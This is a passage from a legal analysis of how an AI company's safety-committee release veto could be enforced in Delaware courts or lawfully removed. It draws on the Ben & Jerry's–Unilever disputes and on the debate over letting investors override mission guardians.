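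The same-day vote exposes the four directors in the example to a claim that they breached the duty of care. In *Van Gorkom*, the Delaware Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting without having read the agreement. Haste alone does not prove gross negligence, and responding to a competitor's launch is a legitimate business aim. In *Omnicare*, the majority was willing to assume that the NCS directors had taken due care, although the directors had faced a 24-hour deadline and never read the whole merger agreement. But those directors had spent months on the company's problems, while the four in the example had received a specific warning and recorded no answer to it.

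Whether the same-day vote was also in bad faith would depend on what the four knew. If they honestly believed the committee was too cautious, they were probably careless at worst. It would be far more damaging if one of them had written that the committee was right but the company had to ship anyway, especially if the committee had warned that the release would be illegal.

### Why the four may still pay nothing

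The year after *Van Gorkom*, the Delaware legislature adopted section 102(b)(7), which allows exculpation clauses, charter terms that protect directors from damages for breaching their duty of care. These clauses cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits. If the example company's charter has such a clause, a stockholder who proves only that the same-day vote was grossly negligent will recover no damages from the four directors.

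In a PBC, directors without a conflict of interest have a further defence. Under section 365(c), their failure to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for exculpation purposes, unless the charter provides otherwise. A founder who wants safety directors to face personal consequences could change this rule in the charter, though good candidates might then refuse to serve.

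A plaintiff who overcomes exculpation must also show that the company lost money. If the model causes no accident and sells well, there may be no loss to recover, however poor the decision was. Harm to the public counts only to the extent that it costs the company money, such as through fines, compensation or lost customers.

The Boeing case shows that directors' legal exposure is real but can be small compared with the harm. The company estimated in 2020 that the crashes and the grounding had cost it more than $22 billion, including litigation. The stockholders' suit settled for $237.5 million (JD Supra, *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*), about 1% of that sum.

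An exculpation clause does not prevent a court from issuing an injunction, so a stockholder whose best evidence is a rushed meeting has a stronger reason to sue before the release than after it.

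## Going to court before the release happens

An injunction is the most valuable remedy for a release veto because it can stop the launch. A judge will consider one only if somebody with standing (the right to bring the claim) asks for it, and in the example company that person has less than ten days to do so.

### Who can sue

| Who sues | Ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the special share | The charter forbids a release without its consent | The trustees must be willing to sue |
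| Stockholder that signed an agreement | The company is about to break its contract | Nobody else can normally enforce the contract |
| Any stockholder, for herself | The company is about to break its charter or bylaws | She must show that the right is hers and not only the company's |
| Any stockholder, for the company | The directors are breaching their duties | She must usually ask the board to sue first |
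| Stockholders of a PBC | The directors failed to balance profit against the public benefit | Section 367 sets a minimum shareholding |
| Outvoted committee members | The other directors are interfering with their powers | They may have no right to sue in the company's name |
| A state attorney general | A charity is neglecting its purpose | There must be a charity |

An ordinary stockholder does best to sue in her own name. To sue for the company, she would first have to ask the board to act, because the four directors who want the release have no conflict of interest that would excuse her from asking. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue in his own name over a claim that directors had signed away their authority. The court noted that such suits are accepted more readily when the plaintiff wants an injunction rather than damages. Section 124 of the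 DGCL also lets a stockholder ask a court to stop an act that the corporation has no power to do. A charter clause that begins "The corporation shall not make a release" would support the argument that the corporation lacks that power, although no court has applied section 124 to a release veto.

Under section 367, stockholders can sue over the balancing duty of a PBC's directors only if, on the day they sue, they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. In a listed company worth $100 billion, the threshold is 0.002% of the shares. The section covers only balancing claims, so a stockholder with a single share could probably still sue over a breach of a charter veto.

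State attorneys general supervise charities, so if the Safety Trust is a charity and its trustees ignore a forbidden release, an attorney general could ask a court to make them act or to replace them. That claim would be against the trustees and would not give the state a general right to enforce a company's veto. Attorneys general can also negotiate their own rights, as those of California and Delaware did with OpenAI.

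### When the committee wants to sue

The three safety directors could sue as directors, as stockholders or in the company's name. *Sinchareonkul*, the glove company case, supports a director's right to sue to protect her own rights on the board. The safety directors could rely on it if the charter gives the committee sole authority over releases, because the other four directors would be taking over a power that belongs to the committee's members.

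A director can't sue on the company's behalf just because she is a director. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), a director of Troy Corporation who owned no stock tried to bring such a suit, known as a derivative suit. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to allow it because stockholders could already bring derivative suits. A safety director who owns shares can sue as a stockholder, but she must first ask the board, which includes the same four colleagues, to bring the suit, or show that asking would be futile.

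The committee can sue in the corporation's name if its mandate allows it, as the mandate of WeWork's special committee did. A mandate to approve or refuse releases might not cover hiring lawyers and suing, so a drafter should add that the committee may go to court in the corporation's name, at the corporation's expense, to enforce its decisions. If only a board resolution grants this power, the four can repeal it along with the veto.

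### What the judge will ask

Delaware judges apply a different test at each stage of a case.

| Order | What the trust must show | How long the order lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | A colorable claim, imminent irreparable harm, and more hardship to itself without the order than to the company with it | Until a fuller hearing |
| Preliminary injunction | A reasonable probability of winning at trial, irreparable harm, and the same balance of hardship | Until the trial is over |
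| Specific performance of a contract | After trial, clear and convincing proof of a valid contract, its own readiness to perform, the inadequacy of damages, and a balance of fairness in its favour | As long as the contract requires |

If the veto is in the charter, the final order would be a permanent injunction instead of specific performance. Under a stockholder agreement, the trust would also have to show that it was ready to perform its own obligations, which would be hard if it had promised to pay for safety evaluations and then stopped paying.

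A temporary restraining order suits a ten-day dispute because the Delaware judge looks mainly at the threatened harm, and the plaintiff needs only a colorable claim. Federal courts in New York are stricter and require the plaintiff to show likely success on the merits for the same kind of order, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap.

A plaintiff who wins an early order usually has to provide security to cover the company's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. In *Guzzetta v. Service Corporation of Westover Hills* (2010), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a wrongly restrained party can recover only from that security, so companies have good reason to ask for a large sum. If the example company expected the new model to earn $2 million a day, it could ask for $180 million to cover a 90-day delay, which the trust almost certainly could not raise.

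### Irreparable harm and the clause that stipulates it

Harm is irreparable if money cannot adequately make up for it. Damages are a poor remedy for violating a safety veto because the trust has no share in the company's sales and would lose no money if the model shipped. The people most at risk are users and strangers, who are not parties to the case. Nobody could say in advance what an accident would cost, and paying the trust would not prevent one.

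The company could respond by asking what harm the trust itself would suffer. The trust's best answer is that it would lose its right to decide whether the model is released, since that right is worthless once the model is out. This answer is safer than predicting a disaster, which would require the judge to assess how likely the disaster was.

A contract can settle much of this in advance. The example company's stockholder agreement could add:

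> A release in breach of this agreement would cause the Trust irreparable harm for which damages would not be an adequate remedy. The Trust may seek an injunction and specific performance, and the Corporation shall not ask it to provide security.

Delaware courts generally enforce a contract's stipulation that money would not be a sufficient remedy for a breach. In *Martin Marietta Materials v. Vulcan Materials* (2012), two producers of crushed stone had exchanged confidential information during friendly merger talks, under agreements that contained this stipulation. Martin Marietta later used the information in a hostile bid for Vulcan. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the stipulation was enough by itself to establish irreparable harm, and upheld an order that stopped the bid for four months.

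The clause proves only one part of the test, so the trust must still show a breach and persuade the judge that the balance of hardship favors an injunction. A judge can also disregard the stipulation if the facts plainly contradict it, as Vice Chancellor Noble wrote in *AM General Holdings v. Renco Group* (2012). The example company's definition of "release" covers even minor corrections, and a judge might not believe that fixing a spelling error in a model's menu would harm the trust irreparably.

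### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

The closest tested precedent for a release veto is the set of disputes between Ben & Jerry's and its parent company. Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont corporation, and the disputes were contract cases in a federal court in New York, so none of the rulings interprets the DGCL. They still show what can happen when a board has final authority over one subject and the owner acts without its approval.

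Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The merger agreement set up a board on which independent directors held the majority and chose their own successors. According to Ben & Jerry's *Verified Complaint* (2022), the board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. A chief executive appointed by Unilever ran the business, but a majority of the board could block any licensing of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. The companies also agreed that a breach would cause irreparable damage and entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. They repeated the governance terms in a shareholders' agreement.

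For two decades the board got its way without going to court. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected, and Unilever dropped the plan.

The court case arose from a dispute over ice cream sales in the West Bank. The board had received complaints about these sales since at least 2013. It appointed a special committee in 2018, and the chairwoman and senior managers visited the region in 2019. In May 2021 the board decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever said publicly that it had always recognised the board's right to make decisions about the social mission. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reported that boycotts of Unilever followed and that several US states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. The article is about two scholars who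 treat the case as a warning to AI companies.

On 29 June 2022, Unilever announced that it had sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to Avi Zinger, the local licensee, who would keep selling in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's board had not consented. It voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against, according to Fortune (2022). Ben & Jerry's filed its complaint on 5 July, six days after the announcement, but Unilever replied that the sale had already closed. The court refused an immediate restraining order and scheduled a hearing.

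### Why the judge refused the injunction

Judge Andrew Carter denied the injunction on 22 August 2022. *Court Denies Ben & Jerry’s Request to Stop Unilever’s Already-Consummated Sale*, on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, quotes his reasons. Ben & Jerry's had argued that Zinger could market future products with a message opposed to Ben & Jerry's own, and that customers would be confused about who controlled the social mission.

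Carter found the first harm "too speculative to constitute irreparable harm". It would occur only if Ben & Jerry's introduced new products, those products carried a message, and Zinger then marketed them with a contrary message. He called the risk of confusion "remote" because Ben & Jerry's had offered no evidence of it and the lawsuit had publicised the company's position. Zinger's products would also carry Hebrew and Arabic trademarks instead of the English ones.

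These reasons concern what might happen to the brand after the sale. In them, Carter did not treat the board's loss of its power to decide as a harm in itself, or mention the irreparable damage clause. Federal courts in New York treat such clauses as evidence at most, but a Delaware judge following *Martin Marietta* would probably have given this one much more weight. Carter found no irreparable harm, so he did not decide whether Unilever had broken the agreement.

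A trust that asked a court to stop an AI release could easily repeat the mistake. It might argue that criminals might use the model to write malware and that the malware might shut down a hospital, but this chain of events is much like the one Carter rejected. The trust would need the committee's test results to show a concrete danger, and it should lead with the loss of its consent right.

### The settlement and the end of the old board

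The parties settled in December 2022, and Zinger kept the business. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Unilever promised to "respect" and "acknowledge" the board's authority and to seek its approval for decisions that affected the brand's integrity or social mission. Unilever also promised $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and at least ten annual payments of $2 million to a group that supports Palestinian farmers.

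In November 2024 the independent directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements about Gaza and some of the promised donations. They later added claims that it had suppressed criticism of Donald Trump and ousted the chief executive for cooperating with them. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the executive had resigned voluntarily.

Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Within days, Magnum adopted new eligibility rules for Ben & Jerry's directors, including a nine-year term limit that counted past service. The Ben & Jerry's merger agreement barred the owner from removing an independent director unless most of the independent directors asked for it in writing. Magnum argued that it had lawfully amended the bylaws, while the directors argued that the new rules amounted to removal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's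 Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that by late January 2026, six of the eight board members were gone and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever.

The ousted directors asked for a restraining order on 10 April 2026, five days before a board meeting. The only detailed account of the hearing is *The Judge Ruled. Here’s What It Actually Means*, from The Rolling Cone, an anonymous newsletter that supports the directors. It reported that Judge Kevin Castel thought a breach of the merger agreement was likely, but denied the order because the directors had waited almost four months. He also let both sides start gathering evidence immediately, on a fast schedule.

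On 21 August 2026, Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the independent directors and the company's charitable foundation could not sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. The directors' powers, which the agreement listed exhaustively, "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry’s" (quoted in DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). Unilever had argued in 2022 that the board had no power to sue, but Carter had not needed to decide the point. The directors had replied that without that power their rights were illusory, because only the owner they were meant to restrain could enforce them.

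The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over the missed payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen called the appointments improper, but a company spokesperson told Wells-Spackman (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026) that they followed the merger agreement. Mittal has also sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation. In September, Magnum accused her of fostering a toxic culture, Claims Journal reported.

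Ben & Jerry's board had a written veto, protected seats and an irreparable damage clause, but the agreement did not expressly let board members enforce the veto in the company's name. One sentence would add that right to the example company's agreement.

### The ten days

Unilever announced its sale too late for anyone to stop it. The Safety Trust is better placed because its agreement requires 30 days' notice of each release, so its lawyers can draft the court papers before the committee votes.

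| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The committee refuses the release 3–0 |
| 1 | The trust learns of the refusal, and the board votes 4–3 to ship |
| 2 | The trust sues and asks for a restraining order and a fast schedule |
| 4 | The judge hears both sides |
| 5 | The judge rules |
| 10 | Planned release |

This schedule is tight but plausible, since the Court of Chancery can hear urgent requests within days. If the trust sued before the board voted, the company could reply that it had not threatened to breach anything. To meet that objection, the trust can ask the company to confirm in writing that it will respect the refusal. If the company won't confirm, its response is evidence of a threat. If the trust waits until day 8, the judge will have almost no time to read the evaluations and will ask why the trust waited a week.

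A restraining order would hold the release until a preliminary injunction hearing, perhaps a few weeks later. A trial takes longer, even when the court treats the case as urgent. Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his $44 billion purchase of the company, and the Court of Chancery expedited the case but still set the trial for October. Many companies would drop or change a launch after a three-month delay, so the restraining order or the preliminary injunction is likely to matter most to the example company.

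The parties could also agree in advance that, if the trust sues within three days of a board vote to release, the company will not ship until the judge has ruled on a preliminary injunction. The trust would then need a restraining order only if the company broke that promise too.

None of this helps if the committee's power comes from a board resolution that the four withdraw on day 1. The plaintiff would then have to challenge the withdrawal itself, most likely as a breach of fiduciary duty.

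### Hosted models and published weights

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the company can switch it off after launch. The company would therefore argue that a launch is reversible and that the judge should let customers use the model until the trial. The trust could answer that switching the model off later would not undo a cyberattack that the model had already helped someone carry out. The judge might choose a compromise, such as a launch to a limited group of customers, on condition that the model is withdrawn if the company loses at trial.

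If the company plans to publish the model's weights, it can no longer argue that the release is reversible. Anyone can copy the files within hours, run them on their own computers and remove the safeguards, and no Delaware judge can order thousands of unknown people around the world to delete them. That makes the threatened harm much easier to prove, and the trust should ask for an order that lasts until the end of the trial. A drafter could write the pause clause so that it delays hosted models until the preliminary injunction ruling and weights until final judgment.

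### After a release in breach

If the company releases the model before any court order, the trust can still sue, but it will need an order that is harder to get. It would have to ask the court to make the company withdraw a hosted model, rather than delay releasing it. In *C&J Energy Services v. City of Miami General Employees'* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a judge should grant an injunction requiring a party to act only after a trial or on undisputed facts. The trust might meet that standard quickly if nobody disputes that the committee refused and the company released the model anyway.

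In the same decision, the Supreme Court criticised an injunction that had changed a merger contract to the disadvantage of a company that had done nothing wrong. Customers who signed two-year contracts for the new model without knowing of the veto could object to an injunction on similar grounds. A judge might therefore bar new sales but let existing customers keep their access for a while.

If the weights had already been published, the court could order the company to take down its own download page and stop releasing updates. It could also declare that the company had broken its promise, which would help the trust in a dispute over the next model. Damages would probably be nominal.

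If the company released a model in defiance of a court order, the judge could hold it in contempt, along with any officers who knew of the order, and impose fines. A chief executive willing to risk a contract claim might hesitate to risk contempt.

### Suing too late

Either side can lose by waiting too long to sue. Opponents who think the veto was invalid from the start should normally sue within three years of its adoption, because after the *Moelis* appeal a court will probably treat the defect as voidable. The rule for bylaws is less certain. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Moelis’ Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges* points out that in *Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court wrote in a footnote that an invalid bylaw is void from the beginning. If that remains the law, a safety bylaw could be challenged many years after its adoption.

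Those who want to uphold the veto have much less time. In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development* (2014), a board dismissed its chief executive, Eldon Klaassen, at a meeting without telling him of the plan beforehand. He helped with the handover and sued about seven months later. The Delaware Supreme Court held that any defect made the dismissal only voidable, and that he had lost the right to challenge it by going along with it. Safety directors who object to a release but then help plan the launch would risk the same result. A trust would run the same risk if it let three models ship without its consent and sued over the fourth, unless it had objected in writing each time.

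## How a valid veto can be lawfully removed

Suppose the example company's charter gives the safety committee its veto, the committee has refused the release, and everyone accepts that the refusal is binding. The four directors who favor the release can still try to change the veto rule, the committee's membership, or the company itself. Each route requires different votes. A veto created by a board resolution or bylaw is the easiest to remove, since four directors can often repeal either at a single meeting.

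### Amending the charter

Under section 242 of the DGCL, the board must first adopt a resolution proposing the amendment, and a majority of the outstanding voting shares must then approve it. Stockholders cannot start the process, so a board that sided with the committee could protect the veto until stockholders replaced enough directors. In the example, the four directors can propose the amendment by a 4–3 vote, and then need 51 of the 100 stockholder votes.

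The required majority is of all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. In 2023 the legislature added an easier standard for some amendments, which need only more votes for than against. *Salama v. Simon* (2024) arose from a dispute over which standard applied to one company's amendment. The easier standard mainly covers changes in the number of shares at listed companies, so it would not help the four remove a release veto.

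A charter can also require a larger vote than the statute does to remove the veto. Section 242(b)(4) then requires the same larger vote to repeal the clause that sets this requirement. Without this rule, holders of 51% of the votes could repeal a 75% requirement and then remove the veto.

The table assumes that the four directors have proposed the repeal and that each group of stockholders votes as a block.

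| Protection in the charter | Founders and employees (55) | Investors and employees (60) | Founders and investors (85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the default (51 votes) | Repeal passes | Repeal passes | Repeal passes |
| 75 votes required | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Class vote for the trust's special share | Passes only if the trust agrees | Passes only if the trust agrees | Passes only if the trust agrees |

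If removing the veto requires 75 votes, the founders and the investors can each block removal on their own, but the employees cannot. Raising the requirement to 86 votes would let the employees block it on their own too.

The four could try to get around the requirement by issuing new voting shares to an investor who favours the release. The investor would need 80 new votes to bring their combined total with the founders and employees to 75%, or 135 of 180 votes. The charter would have to authorise that many shares, and a court would be suspicious of directors who issued them to swing a vote.

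Courts are also suspicious of directors who raise a voting threshold to protect themselves. In *Chesapeake Corp. v. Shore* (2000), the board of Shorewood, a packaging company facing a hostile bid, had raised the share of votes stockholders needed to amend the bylaws. The Court of Chancery struck down the new threshold because it limited stockholders' influence over the company without justification. A safety-minded board would do better to ask stockholders to approve its 75-vote requirement before any dispute begins.

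In a private company, stockholders can approve an amendment by written consent and the company can file it within a day or two, well before the planned release. A listed company that uses written consents must usually send the other stockholders an information statement at least 20 days before the change takes effect. This waiting period alone would push the repeal past the release date.

### Removing directors

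Any two of the three groups in the example can remove safety directors from the board under section 141(k), unless a separate class of shares elected them. The Delaware Code contains two other exceptions that a drafter can use.

The first is for a classified board, which divides its directors into two or three groups whose terms end in different years. Stockholders can remove these directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. A good-faith refusal to release a model would probably not count as cause, so the stockholders would have to wait for each safety director's term to end. The classification should be in the charter, because the court in *Chesapeake* confirmed that stockholders can repeal one that exists only in the bylaws and then seat a new board.

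The other exception is for cumulative voting, which lets stockholders concentrate all their votes on a few candidates. Stockholders then cannot remove a director without cause if the votes against removal would have been enough to elect her. With seven seats and 100 votes, 13 votes are enough to elect one director, so the employees' 15 votes could save one member of the committee. But this protection applies only when stockholders remove part of the board, so a majority could still dismiss all seven directors together.

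### Enlarging the board

The four may find it easier to add directors than to remove them. Section 141(b) leaves the size of the board to the bylaws unless the charter fixes it, and the directors in office normally choose who fills new seats. If the four can amend the bylaws, they can create new seats and fill them with allies at one meeting.

Adding directors does not cancel a veto that the charter gives to the committee alone, but it can defeat a rule that depends on counting directors' votes. If a bylaw requires six votes for a release, the four directors outside the committee can enlarge the board from seven to nine and appoint two allies to reach six. If the bylaw instead required six-sevenths of the directors, they would need 14 allies on a board of 21. Weighted votes have the same weakness. If each of the three committee members has two votes and every other director has one, adding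 three allies changes the result from 4–6 against a release to 7–6 in favor.

Enlarging the board can also dilute a trust's right to elect directors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examined an Anthropic charter that allowed no change in the number of directors without the trust's consent, unless the trust elected at least half of any new ones. Under that rule, a trust that starts with four of seven seats would have at least five of nine, or six of eleven, so enlarging the board without its consent could not end its majority.

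Without such a clause, a trust could cite *Blasius Industries v. Atlas Corp.* (1988), in which the Court of Chancery cancelled the appointment of two directors whom the board had added to stop a stockholder from electing a majority. The case would be less useful to a safety committee if the board were enlarged to outvote its members, because that would not deprive stockholders of an election.

### Merging the veto out of existence

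A merger might remove the consent right of the special share described earlier with only 51 of the 100 ordinary votes. Repealing that right directly would require the trust's agreement, even if all 100 ordinary votes favored repeal.

After a merger under section 251, the surviving company's charter governs. The four could set up an empty subsidiary whose charter contains no release veto and merge the example company into it. They would need a board majority and 51 stockholder votes. Section 251 does not give each class of shares a separate vote, so the trust would have no say, and the merger agreement could exchange its special share for a few dollars.

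Avatex, a Delaware company in poor financial condition, planned a similar manoeuvre in April 1998. It created a subsidiary called Xetava, proposed to merge into it, and intended to rename the surviving company Avatex. Holders of Avatex's preferred stock would have received about 73% of the surviving company's common stock but lost their special rights. Some sued, arguing that the merger needed the consent of two-thirds of their class.

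In an earlier case, *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that preferred stockholders' class vote on harmful charter changes did not cover a merger, because the conversion of their shares harmed them, not the change to the charter. Delaware law also treats section 242, on charter amendments, and section 251, on mergers, as independent, so a company that follows the merger rules does not also have to satisfy the amendment rules.

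Avatex's charter required class consent for any harmful amendment, alteration or repeal, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", a phrase that Warner's charter lacked. Chief Justice Veasey held in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998) that these words gave the preferred stockholders their vote, because the merger would leave the old charter with no legal effect, which amounted to repealing it. He also explained the effects of different wordings.

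| What the charter gives the class a vote on | Does it cover a merger? |
|---|---|
| Amendment, alteration or repeal | No |
| The same, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | Yes, if the merger removes the class's protections and harms it |
| Any merger | Yes |

Courts will not read in a missing protection, because special rights of preferred stock must be clearly expressed. The court ruled only on the wording, not on the claims that the merger was unfair. A trust whose share lacked the extra phrase could still claim unfairness, but it would have to challenge the directors' motives rather than rely on the charter's text.

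### Moving to another state

Section 266 lets a Delaware corporation become a corporation of another state, such as Nevada, if its board and the holders of a majority of its outstanding voting shares approve. Before 2022, every stockholder had to agree. The company adopts a new founding document under the new state's law, and the release veto ends if that document omits it.

A supermajority clause may not prevent this. In the Nevada case mentioned earlier, the charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, required two-thirds of the voting power for amendments. A stockholder argued that the move needed the same vote because it would replace the whole charter. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti read the clause as covering only ordinary charter amendments, much as the *Warner* court had read similar words, so a simple majority was enough. In the example, the founders and employees could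 not use their 55 votes to repeal a veto if repeal required 75, but they could help the four move the company to Nevada without the veto.

A drafter can deal with mergers and moves in one sentence:

> No amendment, alteration or repeal of this Article, whether by merger, consolidation, conversion to another state's law or otherwise, shall take effect without the approval of 75% of all votes and the written consent of the holder of the Class S share.

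If the charter has no such clause, opponents of the move would have to argue that the directors or a controlling stockholder breached their duties. The leading case concerns TripAdvisor and its parent company, whose boards approved moves to Nevada in 2023. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Corporate Conversion Out of Delaware Under Blue Skies* (2025), the stockholder vote would have failed without the controlling stockholder's support. Other stockholders sued, arguing that Nevada law would protect the controlling stockholder and the directors from lawsuits at everyone else's expense. Laster agreed that the defendants might have to prove that the move was entirely fair.

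In *Gregory B. Maffei v. Dennis Palkon* (Valihura, 2025), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision and applied the lenient business judgment rule. The plaintiffs had not identified any existing or threatened claim that the move would defeat, so the supposed benefit was too speculative. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Court Applies Business Judgment Review to Reincorporation* (2025), the decision limits entire fairness to transactions that give a controller a material benefit the other stockholders do not share proportionally.

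The safety committee could point out that its dispute is already under way, so a move that ended the veto would have an immediate and obvious effect. But if the launch raises the value of everyone's shares equally, the founders receive no special benefit, and a court would probably still apply the business judgment rule. The committee's case would be stronger if a controlling founder had a side contract that paid her $50 million when the model shipped. *Maffei* did not involve a veto, so both conclusions are this report's analysis.

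### What happens to a veto in a contract

None of these routes automatically ends a stockholder agreement. In a merger, the surviving company takes over the old company's obligations, and a company that moves to another state keeps its obligations. The trust could therefore still enforce its agreement after a merger that destroyed its special share, which is a good reason to have both.

One weakness of a contract is that the company and the trust can end it without consulting anyone else. The trustees might waive the veto for a single model in return for more safety testing, or give it up permanently in return for a large donation to a cause they favour. A duty under the trust agreement to act for the trust's purpose limits the second kind of bargain only if somebody can enforce that duty. The agreement can make either bargain harder by requiring the safety committee to approve any waiver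 and letting the committee sue if the parties ignore that requirement.

The four might also use a charter amendment to override the contract. The charter prevails over conflicting terms in a stockholder agreement, so a later amendment backed by 51 votes could give the full board sole power over releases "notwithstanding any agreement". The trust's special share might not help, because the statutory class vote protects the rights attached to a share and not its holder's separate contracts. The trust would argue that a company cannot escape its promises by rewriting its own rules. A court might well be sympathetic, but no ruling settles the point. The agreement should at least forbid the company from proposing such an amendment.

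The next table compares the routes when neither the charter nor the contract contains extra protection. The charter veto in the table belongs to the safety committee.

| Route | Votes needed in the example | Veto in the charter | Veto in a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment | Board majority and 51 stockholder votes | Ends | Continues, unless the new charter conflicts with it |
| Removing directors | 51 stockholder votes | Continues, with different people applying it | Continues, but the committee may change |
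| Enlarging the board | Four directors if they can amend the bylaws, otherwise 51 stockholder votes | Continues | Continues |
| Merger into an empty company | Board majority and 51 stockholder votes | Ends, unless the new charter repeats it | Passes to the surviving company |
| Move to another state | Board majority and 51 stockholder votes | Ends, unless the new charter repeats it | Continues |
| Waiver or termination | Board majority and the trust | Continues | Ends, or lapses for one model |

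### The case for letting investors remove a veto

A careful drafter can close most of these routes but may not want to close all of them. Fried and Reiter argue that a company should leave its investors a way out.

Their paper studies what they call self-appointed mission guardians, who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a social purpose. They found only three companies that combined such guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflicted with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can pay managers according to profit, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity. The guardians therefore don't answer to investors and lack incentives to stick to the mission.

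Most critics of these arrangements worry that the guardians will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that risk but emphasise the opposite one, that guardians will both hurt investors and defeat their own purpose. They argue that this happened twice. Ben & Jerry's board tried to stop sales in the West Bank, and the sales became permanent under another owner. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he soon returned and most of them left. Safety-minded researchers later left too, some to start possible competitors.

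The paper favours a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of investors dismiss the guardians. The switch would work mainly as a threat. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to "back off" if investors strongly dislike their plans. The paper argues that investors would use the switch against guardians who were widely seen as unreasonable, but are unlikely to use it when humanity really is in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism or government intervention.

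For a release veto, this argument is strongest over the long run. The example company may trust the veto's current holders, but it cannot know who will hold it in 20 years. Trustees who came to oppose all AI development could refuse every model, including one that fixed a dangerous fault in its predecessor. If nobody could remove the veto, the company's researchers might leave for a competitor that has none.

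Fried and Reiter's argument rests on limited evidence. They acknowledge that only two companies have had guardians whom investors could not remove, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. They also say they do not know whether such guardians are good for society at OpenAI. Unilever sold the Israeli business without the board's consent, and OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Neither episode clearly shows that the guardians were too hard to remove, and both could equally suggest that their powers were too easy to get around. A power to refuse one release is also narrower than a power to dismiss the chief executive.

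### The case against it

A release veto matters most when the stockholders want to release a model and the veto's holder does not. If the stockholders can cancel the veto then, it will mainly stop releases they were willing to give up anyway. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, made a similar objection to Anthropic's trust. It argued that stockholders might never need to use their power to override the trust, because the threat could be enough to keep the trustees from opposing them.

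Fried would agree that the threat restrains guardians, since that is why he likes the kill switch. The dispute is whether investors can tell a reasonable refusal from an unreasonable one. The evidence of danger may be technical and confidential, and most of the people at risk may own no shares. Investors who see a competitor's launch and hear management call the committee overcautious could sincerely conclude that the refusal is unreasonable, even if the committee is right. Fried and Reiter concede that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little.

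AI Lab Watch accepted that somebody might need to intervene if the trust collapsed or acted illegitimately, and it did not argue that the trust should have as much power as possible. It mainly complained that Anthropic had not published the size of the required supermajority, so nobody could judge how independent the trust was. It also worried that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could easily reach the threshold.

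That last worry has been weaker since Anthropic's public offering. Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, but their shares have no general vote. The trust is now more exposed to the founders and employees, who, on Mowshowitz's reading, can overrule it if they act together.

The example company faces the same choice when it sets its threshold. At 75 votes, the founders and investors, who own most of the company and would gain most from the launch, can end the veto together. At 86, the employees must agree as well, which helps protect the veto if they understand the model's risks and are willing to vote against their own financial interest. If the trust has a class vote, the other stockholders cannot end the veto without its consent.

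One possible compromise is to let stockholders abolish the veto but not use the abolition to release a model that the committee has just refused:

> If the stockholders repeal this Article, the corporation shall not release any model that the Safety Committee has already refused until 180 days after the repeal takes effect.

Changing this sentence, including by merger or a move to another state, should require the trust's consent. Otherwise, the same 75 votes could delete it along with the veto. The founders and investors could still dismiss a committee that refused everything, but they would have to wait 180 days to release the model in dispute. No court has considered such a clause. The delay would also be expensive if the committee was wrong, since a competitor with no veto could release a similar model much sooner.

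## A worked test: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee probably has the best documented release veto at any AI developer, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated over it in 2025 and published terms. The veto relies on a board committee, a special class of stock, a charter clause and a contract. The committee belongs to a nonprofit, while a separate public benefit corporation (PBC) develops and sells the models. Both are Delaware corporations. The PBC's directors would find the veto hard to remove, but the nonprofit's directors, most of whom are the same people, would find it much easier.

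### The committee in September 2024

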